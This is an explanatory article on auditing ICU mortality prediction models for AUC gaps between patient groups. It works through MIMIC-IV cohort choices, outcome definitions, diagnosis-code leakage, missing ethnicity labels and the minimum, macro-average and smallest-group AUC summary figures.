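# Measuring AUC gaps between patient groups in ICU mortality prediction

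## Predicting death in intensive care and asking whom the prediction serves

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients who are in danger of dying and need constant monitoring. An ICU mortality model uses the hospital record from a patient's first day or two in the unit to estimate the probability that the patient will die before leaving the hospital. Researchers mostly judge these models by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The usual AUC pools all patients, so it can be high even when the model ranks patients of one ethnicity, age band or insurance type badly. Computing the AUC separately for each group can reveal gaps between groups, but the figures are uncertain for small groups, and a gap can have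 several causes.

### What the models take in and put out

Clinicians have used severity scores to make predictions of this kind for more than forty years. One of the best known is APACHE IV (Acute Physiology, Age, and Chronic Health Evaluation), which uses data from the first 24 hours in the unit. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues explain in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (2018) that staff record physiological measurements, existing illnesses, treatments given and the diagnosis at admission. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these inputs into a probability, then gives the risk of death.

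Newer research models are often neural networks that take in a more detailed record. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, set out a widely reused version of the task, with 17 clinical variables from the first 48 hours of the stay. The variables include heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood glucose and the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside rating of consciousness. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, used 164 features from the first 24 hours. These were 122 measurements from the record, averaged hour by hour; 33 yes-or-no flags for existing illnesses; five demographic features; and four features from the admission record. Whatever the inputs, the model outputs one number per patient, the probability of death during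 that hospital admission.

Meng and colleagues derived the illness flags from diagnosis codes, which hospital coders assign after reviewing the signed notes. A tool running at the bedside at hour 24 would not have these flags in that form.

### What the predictions are for

Mortality predictions have an established use in comparing intensive care units. A manager divides a unit's observed death rate by its average predicted rate to get a standardized mortality ratio. In an example from *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* (Moralez, Amado and colleagues, 2025), 35% of a unit's patients died and the predicted rate was 30%. The ratio is 1.17, which means there were 17% more deaths than predicted from the patients' condition. Researchers also use severity scores to describe the patients in clinical trials (Tracy, Salluh and colleagues, *The case for an international severity of illness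 scoring system*, 2025).

Specialists disagree about using a mortality score for a single patient. Moralez and colleagues advise against it because, in their view, the scores poorly distinguish individual patients who will survive from those who will die. They say the scores should not guide admission to the unit, treatment or the goals of care. Keegan and Soares (2016), in *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, were more permissive. They wrote that a score may help to identify low-risk patients who could move to a less intensive ward, and may assist decisions at the end of life. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, an audit method they tested on synthetic data, list closer monitoring, earlier organ support and earlier conversations with families as actions that a high score might trigger.

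Who is harmed by an error depends on which of these uses the model is put to. If it gives a deteriorating patient a low score, staff may recognise the decline too late to change the outcome. If it gives a high score to someone who would have survived, the family may face a premature conversation about the aims of treatment, or the patient may receive unnecessarily invasive care. The harm is less direct in benchmarking, where a model that underestimates risk in one group will make a hospital that treats many of those patients look worse than it is.

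Reviews of the field give little evidence that AI models for predicting ICU mortality are in clinical use, although Roy and colleagues treat such prediction as a deployed application. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,263 studies published up to June 2024 and placed 74% of them at the prototype stage or earlier. Only 25 studies (2%) had put a model into a clinical environment, and none of these predicted mortality, although that was the most common aim among the less advanced studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025), a later overview of 34 systematic reviews, also found no evidence of routine deployment. Fairness audits of published mortality models are therefore usually done on research models, before anyone's care depends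 on them.

### The records behind the models

Researchers predict death in intensive care from electronic health records, the digital files in which hospitals keep patients' measurements, test results, orders, diagnoses and bills. The share of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States with at least a basic digital system rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 75.5% in 2014, according to *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016). Hospitals seldom let outsiders use these files, so much of the research relies on a few public databases.

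MIMIC-III covers 53,423 adult ICU stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and patients died in hospital in 11.5% of the admissions. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital and starts in 2008, so the two overlap in time and are not independent evidence. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents a release with 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 patients up to 2022. Meng and colleagues used a much earlier release, with records of 50,048 ICU patients. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version released between those two, in which in-hospital mortality was 11.6% of ICU stays. To protect patients, the curators remove names and other identifiers and shift each patient's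 dates by a random amount, keeping the intervals intact. Researchers must complete training in human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement.

The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers more hospitals than MIMIC over a shorter period. Pollard and colleagues drew it from a remote monitoring service run by Philips Healthcare, and it holds 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. MIMIC's Boston hospital did not take part in that service, so eICU can be used to check MIMIC findings on outside data.

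Of the studies in the Berkhout review that built a model, 46% used some version of MIMIC, the Boston dataset, and 6% used eICU. Much of the evidence about patient groups therefore comes from one teaching hospital and reflects its admission practices and its ways of recording ethnicity and insurance.

### The ROC curve and the AUC

To turn a predicted probability into a yes-or-no prediction, someone picks a threshold and flags every patient whose probability is at or above it. Sensitivity is the share flagged among patients who died, and the false-positive rate is the share flagged among survivors. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under this curve.

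Seven invented patients illustrate the calculation. Three died, with predicted risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four survived, with risks of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Patient at that score | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | died | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | survived | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | died | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | survived | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.3 | died | 3/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | survived | 3/3 | 3/4 |
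| 0.1 | survived | 3/3 | 4/4 |

Each death moves the curve up by a third and each survivor moves it right by a quarter. The area under the curve is 0.75, the sum of four strips that are each a quarter wide and have heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1.

The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died scored higher than a randomly chosen survivor. We can calculate it by pairing every patient who died with every survivor, which here gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and counting the pairs in which the patient who died has the higher score. Among the patients who died, the one with a score of 0.9 outranks all four survivors, the one with 0.6 outranks three, and the one with 0.3 outranks two. That makes 9 of 12 pairs, which is again 0.75. A tie would count as half. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024)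 that the area and the share of correctly ordered pairs are identical for any yes-or-no outcome.

### How a good overall figure can hide a badly ranked group

Suppose that the death at 0.3 and the survivor at 0.4 belong to group B and the other five patients to group A. Within group A, the model orders five of six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Group B has only one pair, which the model orders incorrectly, so the AUC there is 0. The overall AUC of 0.75 does not reveal this difference because only one of the 12 pairs is within group B.

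The seven-patient example is small, but the same arithmetic applies to large hospitals. In a hypothetical case, a model has an AUC of 0.90 and a group makes up a tenth of the patients. Mortality is 10% both inside and outside the group, and the distribution of scores is also the same. If the scores are shuffled at random among the group's members, the model's ranking of them becomes worthless and their AUC drops to 0.50. The overall AUC falls only to 0.86, because just 1% of pairs have both patients in the group and 81% don't involve the group at all. The remaining 18% pair a group member with someone outside the group, and the model ranks these pairs less accurately than before. If the group makes up 3% of patients, the overall AUC falls only to 0.89, and neither figure would look alarming in a published paper.

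Pairs of patients from different groups can also inflate a model's AUC. If old patients die more often than young ones, a model that used only age bands would rank many old patients who died above young survivors. Within any one band, it would give everyone the same score, so the AUC there would be 0.5.

Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which chest X-ray classifiers missed disease at the highest rates in patients who belonged to several disadvantaged groups at once, even where the overall AUC exceeded 0.90. Removing group labels from the inputs may not prevent these differences, because other entries in a health record can stand in for access to care or neighbourhood.

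Auditors usually compare groups defined by protected attributes, the characteristics that anti-discrimination law or ethics forbids using as grounds for unfair treatment. Meng and colleagues started with the list in the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lending law that covers age, colour, marital status, national origin, race, receipt of public assistance, religion and sex. They chose ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and insurance type from the attributes recorded in MIMIC-IV. Insurance type is not on the Act's list, where the closest item is receipt of public assistance.

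### Why Meng and colleagues audited with AUC

Fairness has many statistical definitions, and researchers have proved that some of them cannot be satisfied at the same time. Requiring equal rates of predicted death across groups makes little sense here because the risk of death rises with age. Meng and colleagues argue that a score that ignores age could overstate the risk to young patients and encourage unnecessary treatment. They chose to measure the AUC of each group and summarize the results with the lowest value, the plain average and the value for the smallest group, and they gave three reasons for this choice.

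The AUC reflects both missed deaths and false alarms, since the ROC curve plots one rate against the other. But it averages over all thresholds, so two groups with equal AUCs can still have different rates of missed deaths at the threshold a hospital uses. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), which compares several fairness interventions on MIMIC-IV, found that an intervention could look quite different depending on whether it was judged by accuracy and AUC, by sensitivity or by the false-positive rate.

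Their second reason was that deaths are rare, at about 7% of the patients in their study. Many researchers hold that the AUC misleads in that situation and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged patients who died. Van Calster and colleagues reject the charge against the AUC, and McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show why the alternative is a poor tool for comparing groups. They write the AUC as

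AUC = 1 − (average false-positive rate, taken at the score of each patient who died).

In the example, the fractions of survivors ranked above each of the three deaths are 0, 1/4 and 2/4. These false-positive rates average 1/4, and subtracting that from 1 again gives an AUC of 0.75. Every misordered pair lowers the AUC by the same amount. The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, because its formula divides each false-positive rate by the share of all patients scoring above that point.

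Among the seven patients, the model twice scores a survivor just above a patient who died, with 0.7 against 0.6 in group A and 0.4 against 0.3 in group B. Correcting either mistake raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.83. The precision-recall area, computed as average precision, rises from 0.76 to 0.87 after the correction in group A, but only to 0.81 after the one in group B, whose patients have middling scores. A developer who chose models by that measure would have more reason to work on group A.

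McDermott and colleagues tested this with simulated groups in which 5% and 1% of people had the outcome. They altered the ranking at random in small steps, each time keeping the best of 15 versions. Both groups' AUCs rose when they chose the best version by AUC, but the AUC of the group with the rarer outcome fell when they chose by the area under the precision-recall curve. On four real datasets, including MIMIC, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar outcome rates and agreed with the theory where the rates differed more. This is a good argument for using the AUC in an audit across age bands, whose death rates differ widely.

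The third reason was that the AUC can be calculated without choosing a threshold. A sensible threshold depends on how harmful a missed death is compared with a false alarm, and so on the decision that the prediction is meant to inform. A research model has no such decision, so any threshold an auditor picked would be arbitrary. But the AUC cannot show whether a model is fit for use. Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUC, however high, makes a model useful, and the same holds for the AUC of a single group.

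## Choosing the patients, the outcome and the groups

A group's AUC depends partly on which patients researchers include, what they count as a death, and how they sort people into groups, all of which they decide before training a model. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that anyone who tests a system group by group should document such decisions, because some of them change the results. The MIMIC-IV study by Meng and colleagues is a good running example because they published their rules and a full table of patient counts, and several of their choices matter.

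### Which patients count

Meng and colleagues used MIMIC-IV version 0.4. They included each patient's first known ICU stay if the patient was 15 or over and the stay lasted between 12 hours and 10 days, which gave 45,768 stays. They then dropped stays with less than 24 hours of records for the measurements they had chosen, leaving 43,005. Of these patients, 3,188 (7.4%) died in hospital.

Taking one stay per patient keeps the same person from appearing in both the training data and the test data. The lower limit on length of stay excludes many patients who die within hours of arrival, because they never accumulate 24 hours of records. The upper limit excludes patients who are still in the unit on day 11, but nobody can know at hour 24 who they will be. A hospital using the model would have to score those patients too, and the audit doesn't measure how well the model ranks them. If long stays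 are more common in one group, the upper limit also excludes a larger share of that group. The paper doesn't break down the excluded patients by group, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

Version 0.4 also misidentified some ICU stays. Johnson and colleagues, who maintain the database, report in their release notes that their code counted some transfers to ordinary wards as ICU stays and missed some actual ICU stays. They corrected this in version 1.0 in March 2021, a month after Meng and colleagues finished their preprint and more than a year before the journal version, which still uses 0.4. Some of the 43,005 patients were therefore probably never in intensive care. This may partly explain why the death rate is well below the 11.6% in a later release, although the limits on length of stay probably contribute too.

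### The hours of data and the split

The 24 hours of data begin with the first record in the six hours before ICU admission. For some patients, the window therefore starts in the emergency department and ends 18 hours after ICU admission. When a measurement was missing for some hours, Meng and colleagues copied the nearest earlier or later value. When a patient never had the measurement, they used the average from the training set. White patients make up 68% of the cohort, so these averages mostly describe them. Groups whose patients have fewer tests have more of their data filled in with these averages.

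Predicting death is harder when the window is counted from admission than when it is counted back from the end of the stay. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) measured AUC on the last 48 hours before death or discharge. According to the paper, this is an easier task than early warning, and AUCs were substantially lower over whole stays. Group AUCs from studies with different windows are therefore not comparable.

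A measurement window that starts at admission can still end shortly before a death. Some researchers discard the last six hours of measurements before the outcome, since these may show that the patient is already dying. Meng and colleagues skipped this step because 96% of the patients who died had more than 30 hours of measurements before death. The other 4% are about 127 deaths, which are easy for a model to predict and affect the AUC more in a group with few deaths.

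Meng and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of patients to training, 20% to validation (used for tuning) and 20% to the test set, which should contain about 8,600 patients and 640 deaths. A random split does not guarantee that each group is proportionally represented. Only 80 Hispanic patients died in the whole cohort, so we would expect 16 of those deaths in the test set, but chance could easily produce any number from about 9 to 23. Splitting separately within each group, and within deaths and survivors, would remove this variation, but estimates based on so few deaths would still be imprecise.

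### What counts as a death

This study counts a patient as having died if the admission record has a time of death. According to MIMIC's documentation, that field is filled only for deaths in the hospital, and some patients are discharged to hospices. A patient who leaves for a hospice and dies the next day therefore counts as a survivor.

Counting patients discharged to hospice as survivors can distort a comparison between groups. If families in one group choose hospice care more often, more of that group's "survivors" will be close to death, and a good model will give them high risk scores. Ranking these patients above patients who died in the unit lowers the group's AUC, even though the high scores correctly reflect their condition.

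An outcome with a fixed time limit avoids the problem, and newer data make one possible. In version 2.0, released in June 2022, Johnson and colleagues added deaths from state records, which raised the number of ICU patients with a known date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) predicts death within 30 days of ICU admission. The curators matched the state records to patients by name, date of birth and social security number, so the data may miss more deaths among people without a social security number, including some immigrants.

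### The groups and their death rates

*MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021), the study's preprint, has an appendix that lists the number of survivors and deaths in each category. The death rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Attribute | Recorded category | Stays | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | White | 29,334 | 1,924 | 6.6% |
| | Black/African American | 3,942 | 234 | 5.9% |
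| | Other | 2,046 | 132 | 6.5% |
| | Hispanic/Latino | 1,512 | 80 | 5.3% |
| | Asian | 1,251 | 104 | 8.3% |
| | American Indian/Alaska Native | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| | Unknown | 4,251 | 642 | 15.1% |
| | Unable to obtain | 601 | 70 | 11.6% |
| Gender | Female | 18,946 | 1,503 | 7.9% |
| | Male | 24,059 | 1,685 | 7.0% |
| Insurance | Medicare | 18,776 | 1,747 | 9.3% |
| | Medicaid | 3,036 | 190 | 6.3% |
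| | Other | 21,193 | 1,251 | 5.9% |
| All patients | | 43,005 | 3,188 | 7.4% |

Meng and colleagues audited five ethnicity groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic, Other and White. They do not explain whether they counted the 68 American Indian and Alaska Native patients as "Other" or excluded them. Only two of these patients died, too few to support a separate AUC. The five labels are broad. MIMIC's list of changes between its third and fourth versions also includes new ethnicity values, so a "Hispanic" or "Other" group in a MIMIC-III study may not match the group of the same name here.

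They divided age at the quartiles, giving four bands of roughly 10,750 patients each: under 55, 55 to 67, 67 to 78, and 78 or over. Equally sized groups are convenient because none is small, but the youngest band puts teenagers together with people of 54. Quartiles would also fall at different ages in other hospitals, so fixed bands are better for comparing hospitals. The appendix doesn't give deaths by age band, but it does show that the median age was 74 among patients who died and 67 among survivors, and that the oldest quarter of patients accounted for between a quarter and a half of all deaths.

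For marital status, the groups were married (19,868 stays), single (11,410), and divorced or widowed (8,526). Combining divorced and widowed patients is odd because their death rates differed, at 5.9% and 9.9%. That difference probably has more to do with age than with marriage.

Meng and colleagues also repeated the whole audit among patients with blood cancer or metastatic cancer, which has spread from its original site. They used two flags to identify these patients, HEM (1,094 patients, 167 deaths) and METS (2,486 patients, 418 deaths). This smaller audit had at most 585 deaths across all its groups, or fewer if any patient who died had both flags, and only a fifth of the data went into the test set.

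### Patients with no recorded ethnicity

Meng and colleagues dropped patients whose attributes were recorded as "None", "Unknown" or "Unable to obtain" to remove uncertainty from their analysis. For ethnicity, this excluded 4,852 patients, or 11% of the cohort. Of these, 712 (14.7%) died, compared with 6.5% of the other patients. An ethnicity audit without them therefore leaves out 22% of the deaths that a mortality model is supposed to predict.

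A small share of the patients with no recorded ethnicity could change the death rate of a small group. If a tenth of them were Hispanic and died at the same rate as the others with no recorded ethnicity, Hispanic deaths would rise from 80 to 151 and the Hispanic death rate from 5.3% to 7.6%. The Hispanic group has the lowest death rate of the five in the audit, possibly in part because of whose ethnicity was recorded.

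The pattern most likely arises because the sickest patients are the hardest to ask about their ethnicity. The guide to MIMIC's earlier version describes ethnicity as stated by the patient. Patients who arrive unconscious or on a ventilator cannot state it, and registration staff have fewer chances to return and ask those who die on the second day. Marital status fits this explanation because staff also have to ask for it. It is missing for 3,201 patients, 17.5% of whom died. This explanation is an inference from the counts, which do not show the ethnic groups of patients with no recorded ethnicity.

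Race or ethnicity also seems to be unknown less often across the whole hospital than in intensive care. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a later release of MIMIC-IV and did not limit their data to intensive care. Only 3.3% of their 180,640 patients had an unknown race or ethnicity. Because the releases differ, part of the gap may come from corrections to the database.

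Hospital staff record details such as ethnicity afresh at each admission, so an auditor could fill some of the gaps with the ethnicity a patient gave on an earlier visit. Using later visits would bias the results, because only survivors have them. Survivors would gain labels while patients who died stayed unlabelled, which would lower the measured death rate in every named group.

Ethnicity and marital status are also inputs to the models, so a model can learn that the value "Unknown" goes with a doubled risk of death. If clerks keep filling in the field after the first 24 hours, a blank is partly a result of dying early, and the model is learning from the outcome. Meng and colleagues do not specify whether they dropped the unlabelled patients before training or only when they computed the group AUCs. It is also unclear whether patients with no recorded ethnicity still counted in the audits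 by age, gender and insurance. If they removed everyone who was missing either ethnicity or marital status, they lost between 22% and 40% of all deaths, depending on how far the two sets overlap.

### Insurance, income and age

In this study, insurance is closer to a measure of age than of wealth, although researchers often use it to measure wealth. Medicare, the US federal programme, mostly covers people aged 65 and over, along with some younger people with disabilities. Medicaid covers people with low incomes. The source field in version 0.4 has three values: Medicare, Medicaid and Other. Meng and colleagues merged Medicare and Medicaid into one public group and labelled Other as private.

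Medicare patients make up 86% of the merged public group, so its results are mostly theirs. A gap between the public and "private" groups could simply reflect the gap between older and younger patients. As the table shows, 6.3% of Medicaid patients died, close to the 5.9% in the "private" group and well below Medicare's 9.3%. An auditor worried about poor patients would want a separate AUC for the 3,036 Medicaid patients, which the merged group doesn't provide.

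Insurance type and age do not overlap completely. Half of the cohort, about 21,500 patients, is over 67, but only 18,776 patients are recorded as having Medicare, so at least 2,700 patients over 67 must be recorded under Medicaid or "Other". Some older Americans qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, but the insurance field records only one.

Calling the remaining patients private is also doubtful. The old "Other" category presumably included people who paid for themselves or could not pay, so the study's "private" group probably contains uninsured patients, who are among the people for whom an insurance audit matters most. In version 3.0, released in July 2024, Johnson and colleagues expanded the categories to Medicare, Medicaid, Private, Self-pay, No charge and Other. An auditor using this release can separate uninsured patients from privately insured ones, and can compare Medicaid with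 private insurance among patients under 65, where age distorts the comparison much less.

### Diagnosis codes that reveal the outcome

The models' inputs can also distort an audit through leakage, which occurs when a model learns from information that would not exist at the time of prediction. The study's illness flags carry this risk because they come from diagnosis codes, which the hospital bills at discharge, according to MIMIC's *diagnoses icd* page. A patient may arrive with unexplained abdominal pain, develop septic shock and die after a cardiac arrest a week later. All of these appear in the final codes, so a model that uses them is predicting the death partly from events that had not yet happened at the time of prediction.

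Ramadan and colleagues measured how much diagnosis codes reveal about whether a patient died in hospital. They trained three standard types of model on 422,534 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, using only the codes and no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The AUCs for death in hospital were between 0.971 and 0.976. In the logistic regression, a code for brain death multiplied the odds of dying by about 113, and a code for palliative care by 98. One of the other models relied on a code for a scratched cornea, perhaps because staff have time to document a minor injury only when a patient is fairly stable. Of 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome of the same admission, 37 included diagnosis codes among their inputs.

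These AUCs do not apply directly to Meng and colleagues' study. Ramadan and colleagues used the full range of codes and included every hospital admission. Most of those patients are at little risk, which makes ranking easier. The flags in Meng and colleagues' study cover only broad categories of illness, with none for brain death or cardiac arrest. Many of the categories, such as diabetes, are chronic conditions that doctors would often know about on the first day. Others, such as clotting disorders and disturbances of fluids and salts, can begin in the ICU.

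The flags, by contrast, are implausibly rare for intensive care patients with a median age of 67. Only 568 of the 43,005 patients (1.3%) are flagged for heart failure, 131 for high blood pressure, 50 for kidney failure and none for depression. Yet the published analysis ranks the depression flag among the 50 most important inputs to AutoInt, one of the five models. An input with the same value for every patient cannot help a model tell patients apart.

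Some flags also disagree. METS marks 2,486 patients with metastatic cancer, while a separate flag for the same disease marks 398. For AIDS, the two counts are 189 and 46. Johnson and colleagues describe two possible causes in their release notes. In version 0.4, diagnoses were missing for some admissions, and some codes ended in blank spaces. Missing diagnoses should lower both counts for a disease about equally. Trailing spaces are the better explanation because they could make a code fail to match one list and not another. Neither the notes nor the study confirms this.

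A flag that is almost never set can leak very little information into the audit. METS and HEM are set more often, so they could leak more. The separate audit also uses them to identify cancer patients, and the alternative flag for metastatic cancer would have produced a far smaller group.

Leakage can bias a comparison in two ways. If it helps the model equally in every group, all the AUCs move towards 1 and the gaps between them shrink, so the model looks fairer than it would at the bedside. Leakage may also help the model more in some groups than in others. Hospitals write these codes for billing, and if coders are more thorough for patients with one type of insurance, the model's inputs contain more leaked information about those patients.

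### What to report about the cohort and the groups

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which can only suggest where to look next. An audit of 16 groups across five attributes, like this one, is exploratory unless its authors named the expected gaps beforehand. Either way, readers need the following to interpret the group AUCs:

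- The database, its version number, and the number of patients from each group that each exclusion rule removed.
- The hour at which the model makes its prediction, the hours of data it uses, and how close the last measurement can come to a death.
- The definition of death, including what happens to patients who leave for a hospice or die soon after discharge.
- The number of patients and deaths in each group, in the test set as well as in the full cohort.
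- Who supplied the group labels, and which categories the auditors merged, renamed or left out. Insurance needs a table against age.
- How many patients have no label and how many of them died, whether they took part in training, and the AUC among them as a group of their own.
- Which protected attributes the model takes as inputs, and which inputs staff could have written or changed after the time of prediction. The group AUCs should appear both with and without the latter.
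- How common each illness is in each group according to the inputs. Anyone who knows intensive care would have questioned a cohort in which 50 patients out of 43,005 had kidney failure.

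## Computing each group's AUC and the three summary figures

An auditor can compute each group's AUC by counting pairs, given a predicted risk, an outcome and a group label for every test patient. Each of the three summary figures leaves out some information about these AUCs, and none measures how the model ranks patients from different groups against each other.

### Group AUC as a share of pairs

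A group's AUC is the same share of correctly ordered pairs as the overall AUC, counted only among that group's test patients. For a group g with D deaths and S survivors,

AUC(g) = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (D × S).

The number of pairs varies enormously between groups. In the test set of Meng and colleagues, about 16 expected deaths and 286 survivors among Hispanic patients would make roughly 4,600 pairs, while White patients would provide more than two million. A group in which nobody died has no pairs and therefore no AUC.

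Papers differ in how they count ties. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) counts a tie as half a correct pair, as the formula above does. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a study of intensive care data, gives ties no credit. A model that gave every patient the same score would have an AUC of 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, but severity scores in whole points produce them, as does rounding the probabilities before calculating the AUC.

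### The minimum, the macro-average and the smallest group

Five models and 16 groups produce 80 group AUCs, so Meng and colleagues summarized each model with three figures. The minimum AUC is the lowest group AUC. The macro-average AUC is the unweighted average of the group AUCs. The smallest-group AUC is the AUC of the group with the fewest patients.

Suppose a hospital has groups of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 patients, and a model's AUCs in them are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.93.

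| Figure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum AUC | lowest of the three | 0.90 | How good is the ranking in the group where it is worst? |
| Macro-average AUC | (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.93) / 3 | 0.927 | How good is the ranking within a group, on average across groups? |
| Smallest-group AUC | AUC of the 100 patients | 0.93 | How good is the ranking in the group with the fewest patients? |

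An average weighted by number of patients would be 0.945, close to the AUC for the largest group. If the AUC for the group of 100 patients fell to 0.50, no better than chance, this weighted average would drop by only 0.004. The macro-average would drop by 0.143, so giving each group the same weight makes a failure in a small group easier to see.

Meng and colleagues took the three figures from *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020), which used them to test a way of training models without knowing anyone's race or sex. Lahoti and colleagues had no medical data. They used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, law school records to predict who would pass the bar exam, and criminal records to predict who would be rearrested within two years.

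Lahoti and colleagues took their aim from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. For models, this means choosing the one with the highest minimum AUC across groups, even if the differences between groups are large. They preferred this to requiring equal performance, which a developer can achieve by making the model worse for the groups it serves well. They argued that doing so is often unreasonable in healthcare. Only the minimum AUC follows from Rawls's principle, and the macro-average and the AUC of the smallest group are additional descriptions.

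The models in Meng and colleagues' hospital study take demographic features as inputs, whereas Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the data and used them only to group people for the evaluation.

### How the three figures behave

All three figures tend to rise when a model gets better at ranking everyone, and none of them measures the gap between groups. Suppose model X has an AUC of 0.90 in a large group and 0.89 in a small one, while model Y has 0.96 and 0.91. Model Y is ahead on all three figures, although the gap between its groups is five times as large. A high minimum is therefore not evidence that a model ranks patients equally well in every group. A Rawlsian would still choose Y, since both groups are better off with it.

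The size of an AUC gap depends on which AUCs are compared. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) compares each group's AUC with the overall AUC, while many audits compare the best group with the worst. In the income data, the ordinary model of Lahoti and colleagues had an AUC of 0.882 for men, 0.882 for women and 0.898 for everyone together. The gap between men and women is zero, but the AUC for each is 0.016 below the overall AUC.

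Adding groups to an audit can lower the minimum AUC but never raise it. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) reports an intensive care model with an AUC of 0.92 for women, Caucasian patients and patients classed as "other", 0.93 for Native American patients, and 0.82 for patients admitted after a cardiac arrest. The minimum would be 0.92 in an audit of only the four demographic groups, and 0.82 or less in one that also grouped patients by diagnosis.

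Combining attributes produces more groups with fewer patients in each. *Beyond Demographic Balance* divided 4,400 test stays in MIMIC-IV into 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, and the AUCs ranged from 0.542 to 1.000. Half of the combinations had fewer than 46 patients, and the median number of deaths per combination was five. Some of that range is due to chance, because the lowest of 30 noisy estimates would probably be well below the true value even if the model ranked every group equally well. The lowest AUC among 30 groups is therefore not comparable with the lowest among five.

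*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) puts every ethnic group in MIMIC-III other than White patients into a single "Other" group because some groups had few recorded outcomes. Merging the groups makes the estimates less noisy, but it leaves no separate AUC for Black patients.

The macro-average depends on how many categories each attribute has. Meng and colleagues pooled 16 groups from five attributes, so a patient with complete records counts five times, once for each attribute. Ethnicity supplies five of the 16 groups, age four, marital status three, and gender and insurance two each. Ethnicity therefore has two and a half times the weight of gender because the database has more labels for it. Pooling also makes a poor result in one group harder to see, since a fall of 0.16 in the AUC of Asian patients would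 lower the macro-average by only 0.01. A separate macro-average for each attribute would be easier to interpret.

Lahoti and colleagues pooled overlapping groups too. They averaged over White people, Black people, men, women and the four combinations of race and sex, which counts each person three times.

The smallest group does not always have the lowest AUC. In the income data, Black women were the smallest group, but under the new training method they had the highest AUC of the eight groups (0.942), while White men had the lowest (0.881). The smallest-group AUC and the minimum AUC can also move in opposite directions. In the rearrest data, the new method raised the smallest-group AUC from 0.774 to 0.785 but lowered the minimum from 0.674 to 0.658.

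"Smallest" also refers to the number of patients, not the number of deaths. Among the ethnic groups that Meng and colleagues audited, the Asian group has the fewest patients but more deaths than the Hispanic group (104 against 80). An auditor looking for the group with the least evidence about deaths would need to check the Hispanic group, which the smallest-group AUC leaves out.

Researchers who train a model several times can average each group's AUC across runs before taking the minimum, or take the minimum in each run and then average. Suppose two groups have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 in one run and 0.80 and 0.90 in the next. Averaging first gives a minimum of 0.85, while taking the minimum first gives 0.80. This probably explains why Lahoti and colleagues report a minimum of 0.867 for the ordinary model in the income results, although the lowest average for any group is 0.875. The AUC for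 Black women varied a lot between runs, so the lowest AUC in a given run was often below every group's average. Papers should report which method they used.

### Ranking patients from different groups

A group AUC leaves out every pair of patients who belong to different groups. Eight invented patients show how much this can matter.

| Group | Scores of patients who died | Scores of survivors | Group AUC |
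|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |

The ranking is perfect within each group, so all three summary figures are 1. The pooled AUC is 0.75 because the model orders 12 of the 16 pairs correctly. In the other four pairs, a patient from B who died scored below a survivor from A. If a unit could monitor four patients more closely and chose those with the highest scores, it would choose everyone in A, including the two survivors, and miss both patients in B who died.

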